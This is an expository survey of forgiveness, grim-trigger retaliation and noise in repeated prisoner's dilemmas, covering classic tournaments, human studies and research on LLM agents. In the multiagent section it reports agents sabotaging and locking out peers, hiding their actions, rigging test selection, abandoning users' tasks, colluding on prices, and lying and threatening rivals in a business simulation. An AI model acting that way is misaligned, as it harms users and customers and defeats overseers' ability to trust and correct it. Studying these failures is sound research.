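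Nowak and Sigmund found, in a 1993 article in *Nature*, that win-stay, lose-shift could outperform tit-for-tat in evolutionary simulations. Its weakness is that it cooperates every other round with a player who always defects. That player scores 5 and 1 alternately, averaging 3, the same as steady cooperation earns. Because the 5 comes first, anyone who discounts the future at all does better by defecting. With Axelrod's payoffs, the strategy is therefore good at repairing mistakes but does not deter deliberate defection.

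The table compares the rules when each plays a copy of itself. The last column gives a permanent defector's long-run average score against each rule without noise.

| Rule | After an implementation error | After a perception error | Average with 1% implementation errors | Permanent defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Permanent defection | Permanent defection | 1.03 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | Echo until another error | Echo until another error | 2.25 | 1 |
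| Generous tit-for-tat | Echo that dies out | Echo that dies out | 2.97 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | One retaliation | Echo until another error | 2.98 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | One lone defection, then one round of mutual defection | 2.95 | 3 |

Contrite tit-for-tat looks best if the players can agree on what happened. Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod reached a similar conclusion in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), which tested error-tolerant strategies in tournaments with implementation errors. Generosity worked well against opponents whose rules didn't account for noise. Contrition worked even better once the opponents had adapted to noise, while win-stay, lose-shift did well only against some opponents.

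### The second tournament with noise

Knight and colleagues also reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance of reversing each move. Average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped from first place to 28th. Tit-for-tat still cooperated 70% of the time, while the new winner cooperated 61%, slightly less than average.

Grim trigger placed 40th, twelve places higher than in the original tournament. The top three rules had originally placed 47th, 43rd and 36th. All three were nice, but in Axelrod's tables they had scored only 161 to 170 points against TESTER, almost as few as grim trigger. They too had responded to one early defection with a conflict that lasted nearly the whole game.

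This counts against the view that noise always favours forgiveness. Forgiving an error helps if the other player will cooperate again, but many of these opponents either exploited forgiveness or got caught in their own cycles of retaliation. Against them, continuing to cooperate often brings no benefit. Harshness alone was not enough to do well either, since grim trigger finished only 40th.

The contestants had not designed their programs for noise, and Knight and colleagues point out that many would probably have added error correction if they had known about it. In a larger tournament with 272 strategies and 1% noise, tit-for-tat came 70th and grim trigger 111th. The winner of the smaller noisy tournament came fifth, so its success did not depend entirely on Axelrod's contestants. The researchers still recommend being generous in noisy games and adjusting one's cooperation to the average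 level in the field.

### How people respond to noise

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) gave people a much harder version of the problem, in which each move had a 1/8 chance of being reversed. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so games lasted eight rounds on average. Cooperating meant paying a cost to give the partner a larger benefit, and the researchers varied the benefit from 1.5 to 4 times the cost.

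At that error rate, a partner who always means to cooperate will still defect about once in an average game. Two grim-trigger players would typically have their first error by about the fourth round. The researchers estimated which strategies best explained each person's choices and found that many people waited for two or three defections before punishing. Some then returned to cooperation, as tit-for-two-tats does, while others used a delayed form of grim trigger and never cooperated again.

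Fudenberg and his co-authors call a strategy lenient if it overlooks a first defection, and forgiving if it cooperates again after punishing. When the benefit of cooperation was large enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, lenient strategies were among the most successful. A lenient player can keep the threat of permanent punishment without letting an isolated mistake trigger it, though a run of mistakes still would.

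## How AI agents retaliate and how they stop

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, and two older models play short repeated games against each other and against simple programs. When a partner defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It played as a grim-trigger player would, although nobody had given it that rule. Many people in noisy games don't retaliate after a first defection.

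GPT-4's continued retaliation benefited it because the program it was playing against kept cooperating. Against a partner that retaliated, the same strategy would have ended cooperation for good. Simply telling GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes was enough to make it cooperate again from round 3.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2, which were both forgiving in 100-round games if their opponents rarely defected. The newer Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated.

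### Strategies written in advance

A model can also write a whole strategy before the game starts. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and had GPT-4o turn them into programs. The programs played 1,000-round matches with Axelrod's payoffs. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

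The researchers used three kinds of prompt. One described the game, another also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the third began with a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. The table shows the average points per round when two cooperative strategies played each other.

| Model and prompt | No noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, game description | 3.00 | 2.62 |
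| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o, real-world situation | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, game description | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-criticism | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, real-world situation | 2.64 | 2.51 |

At this error rate, two players who always try to cooperate average 2.89 points, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25, and two grim-trigger players average about 1.30. Claude's strategies from the first two prompts therefore did slightly worse than tit-for-tat, but far better than grim trigger. GPT-4o's strategies recovered from errors much more often.

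Claude's strategies frequently compared their own total score with the opponent's, while GPT-4o's did not. An agent using such a rule could mistake an unlucky run of errors for exploitation, although the experiment did not test this. With noise, a prompt that started from a real-world situation helped Claude a great deal, and Willis and colleagues suggest that it made accidental defections easier for the model to recognise. Without noise, the same prompt gave Claude its lowest score, so choosing strategies from a test without errors would have led to the wrong choice.

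### Whether newer models hold grudges

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what rule each model follows by asking it for its first move and its reply to each of the four possible outcomes of a round. They asked each question 50 times, using Axelrod's payoffs and neutral names for the two options.

GPT-4o cooperated only after rounds in which both players had cooperated. This is grim trigger for a player who remembers only one round. Full grim trigger defects forever after a single defection, while this version resumes cooperation if both players cooperate by accident in the same round. If each player independently errs 1% of the time, that happens about once in 10,000 rounds of mutual defection.

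The other four models were more willing to cooperate again after mutual defection. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 21 of 50 trials and Llama 3.3 70B in 28. Claude Sonnet 4 played a rule called Forgiver, which defects only after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected. Two Forgiver players still fall into alternating retaliation after one error, but if a later error leaves both defecting, they immediately return to cooperation. With 1% implementation errors, they would average about 2.74 points a round, well above tit-for-tat.

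Pal and colleagues ran 15 tournaments among the five models' strategies. Claude's strategies won 12 of the 15, and 11 of 15 when no strategy played a copy of itself. The tournaments had no noise, and nearly all the strategies opened with cooperation, so the results provide little evidence about recovery from errors.

Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed the strategies the models played. Llama switched from a generous form of tit-for-tat to grim trigger when the researchers added "Play like a pro". When they told the models to get more points than the other agent, four of the five always defected and Llama again played grim trigger.

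*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games against opponents that followed fixed rules, including grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew the number. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated immediately after an opponent's move, across all cooperation games and opponents.

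| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The figures do not support as sharp a division between the models as Affonso draws. He calls the three Gemini 3 models grudge-holders and compares them to grim trigger, while he places Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 close to tit-for-tat. Both strategies always defect immediately after an opponent's defection. They differ in whether cooperation returns once the opponent cooperates again, and the middle column mixes rounds that follow such a return with rounds of unbroken cooperation. GPT-4.1 also forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

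Affonso argues that forgiving 4% to 9% of defections keeps the Claude models out of permanent mutual defection. Forgiving that often would eventually end the retaliation in a long game. But if two players each forgive 4.5% of the time and otherwise play tit-for-tat, one error leads to about 21 further defections on average, twice the number of rounds in most of these games.

Llama 3.3 70B was generous and cooperative in one study, but in the other it mostly defected, and it cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation. Results for one model in one set-up are therefore weak evidence of a lasting tendency. Affonso also ran only one trial per combination of game and opponent for the most capable models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have since released newer models.

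Unforgiving play has persisted in some newer models, but the evidence for immediate retaliation is much stronger than the evidence for permanent retaliation. Some evidence also suggests that models adapt to their surroundings. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which models played against ten classic rules, including grim trigger, and successful players multiplied. When they kept a random player in the population throughout, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of cooperation after an opponent had exploited it rose from 3.4% to 11.0%, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 15.5% to 23.4%. But they ran each version only once, and the mix of other opponents also changed.

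### Mistaking retaliation for aggression

A model that doesn't follow grim trigger can still get stuck in mutual defection if it misunderstands why the other player is defecting. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which writes out its reasoning before each move. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds each, with 50 games against each of five rules: always cooperate, always defect, random play, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The researchers interrupted its reasoning after every sentence to ask the model which rule its opponent was using and which move it would choose.

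The prompt set a 70% chance of another round, just high enough to make cooperation the best reply to tit-for-tat. The model's probability of cooperating fell from 71% before any reasoning to 35% by the end of it. The probability of defection also rose as games went on, from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten.

The model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects. In 94.6% of the rounds in which it misidentified its opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier and then reasoned its way to a wrong answer. In one round that the researchers examined closely, words related to exploitation appeared in the model's internal activity about 600 tokens, or word fragments, before its written reasoning mentioned exploitation.

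Some of this confusion was unavoidable, because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. After ten rounds of mutual defection, a game against tit-for-tat looks the same as one against permanent defection. The model could have told them apart by cooperating once. If each round has a 70% chance of being followed by another, cooperating once and then resuming mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat yields an expected 7 points, compared with about 3.3 for continued mutual defection. But the model rarely revised its beliefs, so it kept defecting in response to retaliation that its own defections had caused.

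### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports what happened when agents with real tools interfered with each other's work. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model worked for up to four hours on a shared computer system. All three had instructions to rewrite the same Python program, but each in a different language. At the start, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

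Every agent soon found that something was undoing its work. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to protect their own work and sabotage everyone else's. The sabotage became more aggressive, and some agents disguised what they were doing. Each countermeasure gave the other agents more reason to believe in the hostility they had imagined.

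Anthropic sorted the conflicts by outcome into four groups: one agent locked the others out by force, all but one agent gave up and refused to escalate, all three agents accepted a truce, or the conflict was still going when time ran out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

Despite that figure, Mythos 5 did not always avoid conflict. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by locking out the others, then reversed the lockout and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and that they can take forceful action faster.

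The truces followed a similar pattern. An agent worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not acting out of malice. It explained this in messages or files that the others could read, apologised for its own sabotage and removed it, and the agents asked a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and admitted, "I behaved badly". Because these steps usually occurred together, we cannot tell from the successful runs which of them was necessary. There is some independent evidence that the first step matters, because an innocent explanation was also enough to get GPT-4 to cooperate again in 2023.

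The agents' conflict resembled grim trigger because they misread the reason for the interference and then retaliated. The interference itself was real, so this was not the kind of perception error that trapped Ann and Bob. Nobody had programmed a grim trigger, and the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma. The agents had no payoff table and no established cooperation to break, and they could not all complete their tasks as instructed. Unlike two grim-trigger players, they could exchange explanations and change course.

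The agents sometimes reached settlements their users would not have wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they agreed to keep whichever version of the program performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and tried to hide that it was choosing them for that reason. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

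### Agents that return to cooperation

Researchers in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with each other and with people, have tried to prevent this kind of conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents fail. Agents that share a goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fight when they could both gain from cooperating, and agents may collude against people's interests. Conflict can arise without malice when agents have private information or cannot make promises that others believe. Anthropic's agents had private information, since each knew only its own instructions.

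In an earlier approach, from 2017, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich built the return to cooperation into the agents. The agents learned by trial and error in simple video games, where no single move counts as a defection. Each agent learned one cooperative and one selfish way of playing. During a game, it estimated how much its partner had gained by departing from cooperation. Once the gain passed a threshold, the agent played selfishly for long enough to cancel that gain, then cooperated again. The threshold kept small errors from triggering punishment, and the punishment lasted only as long as deterrence required.

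Learning algorithms can also develop temporary punishments that no one designed. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) let pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market, and the algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This pattern resembles the price wars in Green and Porter's cartel model.

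For the firms this was successful cooperation, but their customers paid higher prices. Language models collude even more readily. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3, after one argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Agents without a direct channel still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board.

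Communication does not guarantee cooperation. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Copies of one model tend to reason alike, so they can make the same bad move at once.

### Forgiveness and exploitation

A forgiving agent is also easier to exploit. Like win-stay, lose-shift, Claude Sonnet 4's Forgiver rule does not deter a player who always defects. In one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Claude 3 Haiku was even more forgiving, cooperating 63% of the time after an opponent exploited it and 65% of the time after it exploited an opponent. If it applied those rates to everyone, a patient opponent could defect once, gain 2 points and lose only about 1.7 on average before cooperation resumed.

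Payne and Alloui-Cros also describe a tournament in which each game had a 75% chance of ending after every round. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and died out by the third of five phases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2% and grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. No strategy can sustain cooperation with only a 25% chance of another round, so GPT-4o mini's mistake was to cooperate at all, and the result is weaker evidence against forgiveness than it seems.

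Noise makes exploitation harder to detect, because a deliberate defection can pass for an accident. Willis and colleagues simulated populations that began with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral players and let the successful ones spread. When the players used strategies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated from the basic prompt, aggressive players took over in 4% of populations without noise and 15% with it. With the self-criticism prompt, noise raised the share from 16% to 37%. If aggressive players had no advantage or disadvantage, they would have taken over in about a third of populations.

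Making agents tougher can cause other problems. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) reports that Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, after Anthropic trained it on business tasks and on resisting adversarial agents. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. Anderson wants agents that others cannot exploit but that avoid unnecessary conflict, and he writes that researchers are far from knowing how to balance the two. He adds that pressure to resist exploitation may tie agents more closely to their current goals and make them harder for people to correct.

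Agents can ease the tension by getting better at telling honest partners from dishonest ones. Anthropic tested this ability by having a model make 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped enough for a careful reader to identify the liar, but Anthropic didn't warn the model to look for one. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

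General suspicion would have failed in a second experiment, where groups of four agents could find the best option only if they believed members who held information the others lacked. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. Anthropic argues that no single level of trust can solve both problems. People rely on reputations, courts and peer review to decide whom to believe, and AI agents do not yet have equivalents.
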